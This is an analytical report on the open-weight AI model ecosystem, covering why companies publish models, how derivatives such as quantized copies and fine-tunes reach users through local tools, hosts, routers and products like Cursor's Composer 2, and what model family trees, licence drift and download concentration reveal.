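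Volunteers and businesses aren't always easy to tell apart. Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives and describes it as a community account. Unsloth publishes quantized models and versions ready for fine-tuning. It also makes popular fine-tuning software, which each free model helps to advertise.

Researchers need weights they can inspect and change. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网's account of the autumn report. New releases of scientific models on the hub rose from about 6,200 to 14,800 between comparable periods of 2025 and 2026. A published model supports a researcher's paper or grant application, and the grant or the university often pays for the computing. Governments also fund derivatives,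 for example to get models that work well in their national languages.

Companies adapt models to their own documents and tasks, or build products on them. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports that several companies building AI agents asked for small models specialised in repetitive tasks, and argues that this market is badly underserved. Public repositories contain only part of what companies make, and a firm that has trained a model on its customer records has good reason to keep it private. An older article in The Decoder, *Hugging Face is growing fast with users creating new AI repositories*, quotes the hub's chief executive as saying that it held nearly as many private models as public ones.

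### Why chip makers publish models

The AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. Many of these models are tuned to the publishing company's own chips, 华尔街见闻 reported, citing Hugging Face's summer edition. A developer who downloads one can see how well the chips run and has less work to do before buying or renting them.

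Nvidia trains original models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more than 500 billion weights. AMD uploaded many converted versions of other developers' very large models but released no original base model above 100 billion weights in that period. Publishing conversions makes sense as a way for AMD to catch up, because most AI software already works on Nvidia's chips and potential customers need to know that popular models will run on AMD's chips too.

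AI World gives a much higher count for Nvidia, more than 600 repositories in a year, but that count covers a longer period and includes datasets and training programs as well as models. Nvidia funds AI World's research programme, although AI World says Nvidia had no control over the analysis.

### Why give away an expensive model?

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. A company can profit from giving one away if it earns enough on the other. Nvidia, which gives away models and sells the chips they run on, is the clearest case. Its revenue was $96 billion in a single quarter, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If free models raised that by 0.1%, Nvidia would take in another $96 million, far more than the training bills above. In September, it agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

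Alibaba can earn money from Qwen by renting out cloud computers to run it. Other developers sell access to their own models through an API, or charge for support and customisation. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* attributes this approach to Mistral, Stability AI and, through Tinker, Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines gives away Inkling's weights and charges for fine-tuning it. It charges $1.50 per million tokens to train Inkling 2 Small and $6.60 to train Qwen3.5-397B, which uses the same number of weights per token. The lower price gives customers a reason to choose Inkling, though the difference may partly reflect how efficiently each model runs.

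A free model can also benefit its developer indirectly. Outside researchers test and improve it, and the developer can use what they learn in the next version. Lambert points out that when Meta's Llama was the leading open model, researchers in both the United States and China experimented on it, and that Qwen now has this role. A well-known model may also help a lab hire researchers and attract investors.

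Once a lab has paid to train a model, publishing it loses the lab only the sales that the free version displaces. Publishing can therefore make sense even if the model will never earn back its training cost. But the lab still needs funding to train the next model.

The complements argument is weaker for labs that mainly sell access to their own models. Other hosting companies can run the same weights and undercut the lab, since they have no training costs to recover. A chip maker doesn't have this problem, because whoever hosts the model still needs chips. So we would expect publishing to shift towards companies with a strong complement, and in the United States it has. Google and Meta used to lead open releases there, but Nvidia and AMD now publish the most.

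It is much less clear whether the other labs profit from open releases. Lambert, who helps to build Olmo, argues that only the most successful open models get any adoption, and that many small and mid-sized developers will have to find a niche or another business plan. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of the year. DeepSeek's price increase in August fits that prediction, but it could also simply reflect the rising cost of computing, which Tinker blamed when it raised its own prices in July.

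Labs have changed their minds in both directions about releasing open models. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 repositories in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Meta lost its lead in open models and returned in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion weights under a permissive licence. These reversals suggest that the companies are unsure what a free model is worth. Outsiders can't easily check its value, because a rise in cloud or API sales could have many other causes.

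### Who earns money from derivatives?

Someone who uploads a quantized copy or a merge usually earns nothing from it directly. Downloads are free, and anyone who tried to charge would compete with people who can make the same file for a few dollars. A maker can earn money from a derivative by having something that others can't easily copy, such as private data, customers or a product built around the model. The firm with 2 million invoices, for example, saves $7,000 a month without having to sell the model.

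Companies that supply makers of derivative models have a more dependable income, because services such as Tinker and Beam get paid whether or not the resulting model is any good. Tinker charges for training on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI, and the most permissive licences don't require it to share that revenue with those developers. So companies that didn't help train an expensive base model get some of its value, as do users who pay nothing.

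### Repositories created by AI agents

Besides money, making a derivative takes time to write a training script, run the job and upload the result. AI agents can now do all of this. They created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. The hub gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year, or 200,000 a month, so if September was typical, agents created nearly 30,000 that month. About 6,500 of these were Spaces, the hub's hosted applications. The rest were models and datasets, but the published figures don't show how many were derivative models.

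Hugging Face identifies agents by a tag that its Python library adds to requests when it detects a coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. The count misses agents that contact the hub in other ways, so the true share could be higher. But the tag shows only which tool made the request, and a person may have chosen the base model and the data and asked the agent to do the rest.

The number of Spaces created by agents more than doubled from about 3,000 in April, but some of that growth probably comes from how they were counted. Hugging Face introduced the tag on 3 April and tools adopted it at different times, so it recommends starting comparisons in May. Still, agents' work has also grown quickly on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started more than 40% of pull requests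 (proposed changes to code) there in September, up from 17% in March.

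## By what routes does a model reach the people who use it?

Most people can't do much with a model's weights until someone else makes the model usable. A volunteer or company may convert it to run on an ordinary computer, a hosting company may run it and sell access, or a software company may build it into a product. People have the most choice over which version they get when they run the model at home and the least when they use a finished product.

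### Running a model at home

Suppose someone wants to run Google's Gemma 4 31B on their own computer. At 16 bits each, its 31 billion weights take up 62 GB, more memory than most home computers have. So a converter, such as the company Unsloth, downloads the original, quantizes it to make it smaller and publishes the result in the GGUF format, which packs the weights, tokenizer and settings together. The user then opens a program that can run GGUF files, such as LM Studio, a desktop application with a searchable catalogue, or Ollama, which downloads a model when the user types its name.

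According to a Hugging Face post that links to Unsloth's versions, Gemma 4 31B needs about 18 GB of memory and the two smallest models in the family need about 6 GB. A laptop with 16 GB can therefore run the small models but not this version of the large one, so its owner has to find or make a more compressed copy. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (lvwerra, 2026), for example, lists a one-bit version of a 27-billion-weight model that takes up 3.9 GB and produces about 44 tokens per second on a laptop.

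Several people make decisions before the user chooses a model. The original developer decides which sizes to release. Contributors to llama.cpp have to add code for each new architecture before the program can run it. People who convert models decide which ones to convert and how many bits to use per weight, and the makers of LM Studio or Ollama decide which models their programs suggest first.

That first suggestion matters because many users will accept it. One small publisher's Qwen conversion on Hugging Face comes in versions from 2 to 8 bits, but the ready-made command on its page fetches a 4-bit one. Ollama usually downloads a 4-bit version too. This is sensible for a model with many billions of weights but not for a tiny one. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights did much worse at 4 bits than at 8, although the 8-bit weights would take up only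 about 0.3 GB more. (They used a different quantization method, so the loss in a GGUF file may not be the same.)

Outsiders make nearly all the conversions. Of 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models on the hub, Qwen published 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report. Outsiders are also quick. A dataset on Hugging Face shows that Unsloth created a repository for a GGUF version of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released the model. An individual known as bartowski created one for a distilled version less than an hour later. The two repositories had about 8.0 million and 3.5 million downloads by late October. Developers' own conversions can take longer. Tencent published one for its Hy3 model within eleven days of the model's release in July 2026, according to lvwerra.

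None of these converters can stop others from converting the same model, and a conversion costs a few dollars at most. Their influence comes from publishing early, having a name that users trust, or supplying the copy that a popular program shows first.

### How fast is local use growing?

GGUF versions of Qwen models received about 39.6 million downloads a month in 2026, nearly twice as many as those of Google's Gemma and more than five times as many as those of Llama, 华尔街见闻 reported, citing Hugging Face's summer edition. The number of people downloading them is much lower, because one person may download many versions and automated systems download files repeatedly.

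According to the same report, the number of repositories that declare the "gguf" library rose by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number of all model repositories rose by 21.5%. But the number of GGUF models can't have grown almost sixfold in that time. Delangue (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, counted 176,000 public GGUF models on 10 May, with about 5,100 new ones a month from October to February and about 9,200 a month in March and April. At those rates, the hub had roughly 145,000 at the start of the year. A 464% rise would have added more than 650,000 by the end of July, but the hub gained only about 530,000 models of all kinds.

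The 464% increase is probably so large because it started from a much smaller group. Publishers label their repositories with the library that runs them, and many older GGUF repositories probably lacked this label, so part of the increase may come from better labelling. Delangue's monthly counts are a better guide, and they show that the rate of new conversions nearly doubled in the spring.

### How much do independent developers steer?

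Longpre and colleagues found that independent developers' share of downloads on Hugging Face rose from 17% before 2023 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69% to 37%. Hugging Face concludes in its spring report that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

The conclusion is plausible, but the 39% is weak evidence for it. That figure includes everything that independent accounts publish, including original models and image styles. Quantized models from publishers of all kinds made up 12.2% of downloads in the same sample in 2025. Even if independent developers had published all of them, these models would account for less than a third of the 39%.

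The timing doesn't fit very well either. The share had already reached 34% in 2023 and was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024. Longpre and colleagues connect the early rise to Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, which thousands of people adapted to draw in particular styles. The boom in running language models at home came later.

At the same time, the 39% leaves out some of the most important converters. The dataset classes Unsloth as a company. Another part of the data on Hugging Face shows that it classes lmstudio-community, which publishes converted models for LM Studio users, as a community. That account had 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any original developer. I think this figure and Qwen's 54 official conversions out of 28,531 support Hugging Face's conclusion much better than the 39% does.

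Download figures don't count people who use a model through a host or inside a product. The 39% therefore measures only what independent developers contribute to downloads from one hub, not how much they affect users in general.

### Renting access from a host

Almost no one can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each and need at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory apiece. At $2 an hour per GPU, that costs about $26,000 a month, even when no one is using the model. Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

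An inference provider spreads this cost over many customers. It downloads the weights, decides how precisely to store them and how long a conversation to allow, sets a price, and offers the model to customers. It has good reason to choose models already in demand, because each token costs far less to produce when the hardware is busy. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offers DeepSeek, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

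Hosting services usually don't offer obscure derivatives. The small publisher's Qwen conversion had 726 downloads in a month, and according to its page, no inference provider runs it. Anyone who wants to use it has to run it on their own machine or rent a GPU. Adapters are more likely to be hosted, since a host can run many of them on one copy of the base model, but only if the host already offers that base.

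We expect hosts to drop older models fairly often. Hugging Face's spring report puts the average period of interest in an open model at about six weeks, with a peak almost immediately after release, and a host that keeps an unpopular model running pays for hardware that could earn more with a newer one. When a host drops a model, customers can take the same weights to another host, which they couldn't do with a closed model, but only if one is willing to run them at a reasonable price. People who run a copy at home can keep using it after hosts drop it.

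### What routers choose

Many customers reach hosts through a router such as OpenRouter, which gives them access to many hosts with one account. The customer names a model, and the router picks a host that offers it, usually based on price and availability. If that host fails, the router tries another. Mozilla reports that Stripe, the payments company, agreed on 19 August 2026 to buy OpenRouter.

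Some routers also pick the model, sending easy tasks to a cheap one and hard tasks to an expensive one. 龙 reports, citing research by the bank UBS, that this has become a central way for companies to control their AI spending, and that simple tasks increasingly go to low-priced models, including Chinese open-weight ones. In August, Nvidia published NeMo Switchyard, a free library for this kind of routing. When a company uses such a router, its employees or customers may get answers from several models without knowing which model produced each answer.

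Open-weight models handled almost a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for building web applications, in June 2026, according to 龙. It is hard to say how typical such platforms are. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's figures to measure the popularity of open models because its users and selection are limited, and because its traffic is skewed towards models that customers can't get through an API elsewhere.

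### Do all hosts serve the same model equally well?

Two hosts can offer the same model under the same name and still give answers of different quality. One may store the weights at 4 bits and the other at 16, or one may format conversations differently from the model's training data. Hosts compete on price, and lower precision saves money, so a customer who always picks the cheapest host may get a worse version.

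Moonshot reported in 2025 that hosts differed significantly in how reliably its Kimi K2 model called tools, such as a search engine or a program, and published a test that customers could use to compare hosts. Mistakes in tool calls can ruin a long task, because an agent may call tools hundreds of times. The faulty 8-bit copy in the Finnish study of patient records shows how much a bad set-up can matter, although that study didn't test commercial hosts.

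A router may send one request to a careful host and the next to a careless one, so the quality a customer gets from the same model can vary from one request to the next. Customers who care about quality can choose a single host and run their own test questions on it, but they lose some of the convenience they were paying the router for.

### Inside a finished product

Cursor, an American company, makes a program in which AI agents write and edit code. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model for these agents. According to VentureBeat, Cursor attributed the model's improvement to the company's first run of continued pretraining, which gave it a stronger starting point for further training. "Continued" implies that Cursor started with a pretrained model, but Cursor didn't name that model or its developer in the launch materials.

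Cursor didn't tell customers at launch that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". Moonshot added that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. So Moonshot knew about the arrangement, or at least approved of it afterwards.

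Cursor then gave a full account in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company compared possible base models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming, and how well they kept track of a program's changing state. It also considered how efficiently each would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Rush's post on Cursor's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*, also names the base and thanks the teams behind Kimi and Fireworks.

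Cursor trained Kimi further in two main stages. The first used a large collection of text, most of it code. Cursor used passages of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then trained the model for a shorter period on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and briefly on specific coding tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program adjusts its weights to make the more successful attempts more likely. Cursor ran these tasks in a copy of its own product, with the same tools the finished model would have.

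To check whether the first stage was worth the expense, Cursor tried it on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It trained three copies on different amounts of code, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also did better on coding tasks. This suggests the quality of the base model matters even when a company plans a lot of its own training, and helps explain why Cursor started from such a large model.

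Composer 2 is a derivative of Kimi K2.5 because Cursor started with Kimi's weights and trained them further, however long that training lasted. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, eWeek reports. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as had gone into Kimi, though this doesn't mean that three-quarters of the model's ability came from Cursor. Without Kimi or a similar model, Cursor would have had to pay for the pretraining too.

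Composer 2.5, which followed in May, uses the same base, Kimi K2.5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At launch, it was available only inside Cursor's program (Digital Applied, 2026). Programmers can download Kimi K2.5, but not the version that Cursor trained.

Other companies' use of open models has also come to light haphazardly. In April 2026, two US House committees wrote to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and to Airbnb about their use of Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Airbnb replied that it mostly used American models and ran a limited number of Chinese open ones only through approved providers in the United States, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. In July the committees wrote to DoorDash, a delivery company, after one of its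 founders posted that the company gave lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6 (Tolomia, 2026). These companies drew attention because the models were Chinese, so we can't tell from these cases how many products run on an open model that their makers don't name.

A company can also change the base model under its product without giving users any say. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. In May, Cursor had announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. If Cursor replaces the current Composer, its customers will have to accept the new model or switch to another product, because they have no copy of the old one to run.

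## What do the family trees of open models look like?

Most family trees of open models on Hugging Face are wide and shallow, because many people adapt the same base model and few adapt somebody else's adaptation. The trees are large enough to show clear patterns, but they contain only public models and link two models only if a publisher named one as the parent of the other. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, descends from Kimi K2.5 but is missing from Kimi's tree because Cursor never published the weights.

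### Size and depth

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped all 1.86 million models that were public on the hub at the time. They downloaded each model's metadata (the labels that describe it) and looked for tags that name a parent. For example, a tag beginning with "base_model:finetune:" names the model that the publisher fine-tuned. Different sizes of a model usually count as separate families, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B each have their own tree.

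IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had a fairly small tree, with 147 models in five generations. The base model had 18 children, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

Family trees across the whole hub have the same shape. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links from a model to one of its fine-tunes. About 21% of these fine-tunes also had a recorded grandparent, and 6% had a great-grandparent. There were 119.8 million pairs of siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent). That is an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tune, though a few very large families raise the average.

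Some chains are much longer, at nearly 40 generations. One person could produce such a chain by publishing every stage of a long training run as a new model, so a long chain doesn't necessarily mean that many people built on one another's work.

Missing labels hide parts of the family trees. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the licence and derivation-method labels were empty (*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, 2026). They trained a program to guess the missing labels from each model's tags and configuration file. With these guesses included, the number of chains with a labelled method rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern, at 57%. The guesses suggest that publishers often fine-tune a model without labelling the result as a fine-tune.

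Long chains also account for few downloads. Longpre and colleagues had annotators trace the origins of 2,875 popular models, each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025. About 7% of downloads went to models two or more steps from their origin. The share for the whole hub could be higher, because the sample covers only about half of all downloads and leaves out less popular models, which probably include more derivatives of derivatives.

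### Why siblings can be more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues compared models by their metadata, which they treat as a kind of DNA. For each model, they gave every term a score, which is high if the term is frequent in that model's metadata and rare in other models'. They then used cosine similarity to measure how alike two models' lists of scores were. Two other measures gave the same overall pattern, and so did comparisons of the models' descriptions.

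Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two siblings (models derived from the same parent) resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled their parent, so their makers must tend to make the same changes. If labels changed at random, siblings would resemble their parent more than each other. Suppose each label had a 15% chance of changing in each derivative. A child would keep 85% of its parent's labels, but two siblings would both keep a given label only 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), and they would rarely change it to the same new value.

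For example, suppose the parent's labels are Gemma licence, English, French, German and text generation. Two people fine-tune it using the same training program but different datasets. Both new models have the labels Apache licence, English, text generation and the program's name, and each has a fifth label naming its dataset. The siblings share four of their five labels, while each shares only two with the parent. If all labels count equally, the cosine similarity is 0.8 between the siblings and 0.4 between parent and child.

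The comparison may add to the effect. Every fine-tune in a tree has a tag that marks it as a derivative, but the model at the top does not. If the metadata included these tags, they alone would have made siblings somewhat more similar to each other.

The result also covers only labels. For weights the order is probably reversed, with siblings farther from each other than from their parent. Ilharco and colleagues found that the changes different fine-tunes make to a base model's weights are usually close to perpendicular. If two such changes are the same size, the siblings are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the parent.

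### Licences

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the licence label changed in 15% of them. The changes usually went in a consistent direction. The researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes went from a licence earlier in that order to a later one. If changes were equally common in both directions, no order could fit much more than half of them.

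Seven of the first eight licences in this order were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licences, which restrict how people may use a model. The later ones were mostly permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, or copyleft licences, which require people who share a changed version to keep the same terms, though the last eight also included an OpenRAIL licence and one that forbids commercial use.

When derivatives of Gemma models switched to a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though the Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's agreement. The NeurIPS version of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes such changes as often violating the original terms.

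Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. That may be true, but a licence label is poor evidence of what a model's maker wants. A publisher can choose it from a list without reading the licence, and a program that filled in "Apache 2.0" by default would produce the same drift. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full text of the licence, which these licences require anyone passing on the work to include. This suggests that many publishers fill in the label and do nothing more about the licence. It doesn't show that makers of derivatives are unusually careless, because large organisations did no better.

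Restrictive terms also disappear when people build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), developers kept licences written specially for machine learning in only 4.2% of such steps. However, a program may load a model from Hugging Face without including its weights, so the program's author may have intended the permissive licence to cover only the program's own code.

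### Languages

More than 75% of the models that list any language list English, and Chinese comes second at 4.4%. Base models with large families tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes tend to list one or a few. When the listed languages change from a model to its fine-tune, they shift overwhelmingly towards English. Laufer and colleagues saw no comparable shift towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese base models.

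A model with a shorter list of languages may still work in the others. If someone fine-tunes a multilingual model on English medical questions and lists only English, the label describes the new training data. The model may answer in French as well as before, or worse, and only a test in French would show which. So the drift is reasonable evidence that makers mostly train on English data, but weak evidence about what their models can do. It also doesn't show that makers prefer English, because English data may be easier to find. Some makers deliberately train models for other languages, as with the SEA-LION versions of Llama for Southeast Asia.

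### Descriptions

On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. The cards of about 30% of derivatives contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantized copies, which suggests that fine-tuning software writes the text.

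This drift therefore mainly reflects what the software fills in and what makers leave unchanged. Few makers seem to think a longer description is worth the effort, which is understandable for an experiment that nobody else may use. A short card can be enough for a quantized copy if it links to the original's description. A short card is a bigger problem for a fine-tune, because the parent's card can't describe the new training data. Only 7.1% of models on the hub declare their training datasets in their metadata, according to *Don't Trust the Label*.

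Laufer and colleagues also found that nearly all models in family trees have a card, compared with 67% of models overall. This is probably because publishers normally name a model's parent in the card's header, so a model without a card is unlikely to appear in a tree.

### How image-and-text models enter the trees

Makers of derivatives often change a model's task label (it differed between parent and child in 23% of links), but they rarely turn a text model into one that also handles images. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same dataset, a snapshot from July 2025, and found that only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generation models (0.218%) had an image-and-text label. The rates were 0.104% for merges and 0.133% for quantized copies.

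Quantization can't teach a model to process images, so all 14 of these cases among quantized copies must come from wrong or inconsistent labels. If labelling problems alone can produce a rate of 0.133%, the true rate for fine-tunes may be well below 0.218%.

To handle images, a text model needs an image encoder that turns pictures into numbers it can use, and it needs training on pictures paired with text. This is much more work than an ordinary fine-tune. About 60% of image-and-text models on the hub have no recorded parent. Once an image-and-text model exists, though, other people readily adapt it. Of the 1,063 fine-tunes with an image-and-text label, 94.5% had a parent with such a label.

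Cebrian found that a few image-and-text models were the parents of many fine-tunes, a pattern similar to the founder effect in biology, where a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it. Donut-base, from the Korean company Naver, was the parent in 28.2% of the links between image-and-text models and their fine-tunes, and the top three parents accounted for 48.9%. Four Qwen models among the top seven together accounted for 29.1%. The sample had only about 1,500 links, and concentration was highest early on, before more founders appeared.

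A founder in this sense can be built on an existing model rather than trained from scratch. The second-largest founder, llava-v1.6-mistral-7b-hf, uses the text model Mistral 7B, as its name indicates. Cebrian acknowledges that many image-and-text models contain an existing text model. The low rates therefore show that ordinary fine-tuning seldom adds the ability to handle images, but not that image-and-text models are rarely built on text models.

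Unsloth's 4-bit copy of Gemma 3 4B is another founder, with 52 recorded fine-tunes. Google tuned a pretrained model to follow instructions, Unsloth quantized the result, and other people fine-tuned the quantized copy. These fine-tunes are three steps from the pretrained model, but only the last step involved training by anyone outside Google. A model's depth in a tree can therefore be a poor guide to how much outsiders have changed it.

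### How long does a model hold attention?

Hugging Face's figure of six weeks for the average length of interest in a model comes from Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*. They collected the comments and pull requests on the pages of 1.12 million models from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or pull requests. Activity on a model's page lasted 43.49 days on average, and the average model attracted about two participants.

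Most models were active for less time than the average, because a few long-lived models raise it and some of the late activity came from bots. Even popular models, those with more than 100 contributors, generally showed a moderate to strong decline in activity over time.

Choksi and colleagues found that people often move on to newer models. Users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple chips, concentrated on one release after another and rarely returned to old ones. In ordinary open-source software, contributors keep improving the same code, which gives them a reason to stay with a project. Outsiders can do little to improve a finished set of weights on the model's page, so many of their contributions there are corrections to the documentation.

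If a better base model appears every few months, someone making a new fine-tune has good reason to start from that instead of from a fine-tune of the old one, which may help explain why the trees are shallow. The ten largest families in Laufer and colleagues' data grew slowly at first, then rapidly, before levelling off.

However, people can use a model for years without commenting on its page. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) ranks models from before 2022 by how much of their peak use in research remained in 2025, and the top ten were all base or pretrained models. Downloads, by contrast, can continue after people lose interest. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading the small model OPT-125M. Their main analysis therefore counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

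### How far does the comparison with evolution go?

The comparison with evolution is useful because it gives researchers testable predictions. If changes between generations were random, a child model would resemble its parent more than its sibling. Laufer and colleagues found the opposite, which is evidence that makers, or their software, were changing labels in consistent ways.

People who make derivatives choose the base model, the data and often the result they want, whereas natural mutations don't occur because an organism needs them. Animal breeding is a closer comparison, since breeders also select parents for particular traits. It doesn't fit licence labels very well, though, because a publisher can change a label without changing the model.

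A model can also have more than two parents, because people can merge several fine-tunes at once. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their similarity analysis and used only the first-listed parent when they measured depth. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) likewise assumes that every model except the root has exactly one parent and that no generation is missing. These choices simplify the analysis but leave out some of a merged model's ancestors.

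Laufer and colleagues suggest that nearly all models could end up in one connected network if merging becomes more popular. Merging alone seems unlikely to do this, because it usually works only between models with a common base, so most merges would join branches of the same tree. Distillation can connect unrelated families, as with R1 and Llama, but the trees may not show those links.

Finally, people can make new derivatives from exactly the same weights years after a model's release, as long as someone keeps the files. Anyone who dislikes the changes in a fine-tune can therefore go back to the base model and start again, which adds another child to the first generation instead of making the tree deeper.

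## How concentrated is use, and on which base models?

Family trees show which models people build on, but not how much people use the resulting models. Downloads, hosted use and research papers give a rough idea of this use. By each measure, a few developers account for most use of open-weight language models, but the leader varies. Alibaba's Qwen is well ahead in downloads, new derivatives and papers, while DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies lead on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hosting companies.

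### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-k share, the percentage of use that goes to the k most-used models or developers. It doesn't show how use is divided among those k. For example, a top-two share of 60% could mean 30% each, or 59% and 1%.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every competitor's share. It is the sum of the squared percentages:

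HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 10,000 if one competitor has the whole market and close to zero if thousands have tiny shares. Squaring gives large shares much more weight, so one developer with 50% adds 2,500, while ten developers with 5% each add 250 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of competitors with equal shares that would produce the same result, so an HHI of 2,000 is equivalent to five equal competitors. Some researchers use fractions instead of percentages, which puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1.

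The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all the competitors. Take the difference in downloads between every possible pair of models, average these differences, and divide by twice the average number of downloads:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of downloads for model i, n is the number of models and x̄ is the average number of downloads per model. The result is 0 if all models have the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a tiny fraction of them accounts for nearly all downloads.

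The Gini coefficient can mislead on a hub with many abandoned experiments. Suppose five models have 20 downloads each. The Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is 2,000. If someone uploads 95 more models that nobody downloads, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.95, while the HHI stays at 2,000 because downloads are still split evenly among the same five models.

### Why it matters who gets credit for a derivative

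Suppose each of those five models has its own repository, and four of them are derivatives of one base. The HHI by repository is 2,000. Grouping downloads by base gives one base 80% and the other 20%, which raises the HHI to 80² + 20² = 6,800. That is equivalent to about 1.5 equal competitors instead of five.

Qwen's share of downloads depends heavily on whether they are credited to the original developer or the uploader. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis written by AI models, follows each language model's "base_model" links back to the original model and credits the downloads to its developer. By this count, Qwen had 51% of downloads in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier and 7% in July 2024. But 38% of Qwen's downloads were of copies and adaptations in other people's accounts. Crediting the uploaders instead would reduce Qwen's share to about 32%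 and its contribution to the HHI from 2,600 to 1,000.

Crediting downloads to the uploader would reduce Mistral's total even more, because 70% of its family's downloads were of models uploaded by other accounts. For OpenAI the figure was 8%.

Each method suits a different question. Crediting the uploader shows whose files people download, and therefore who could tamper with them, while crediting the base model shows whose training most users depend on.

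### From Google and Meta to Qwen and DeepSeek

The longest record of downloads comes from Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads. The data covers every kind of model, including image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare texts.

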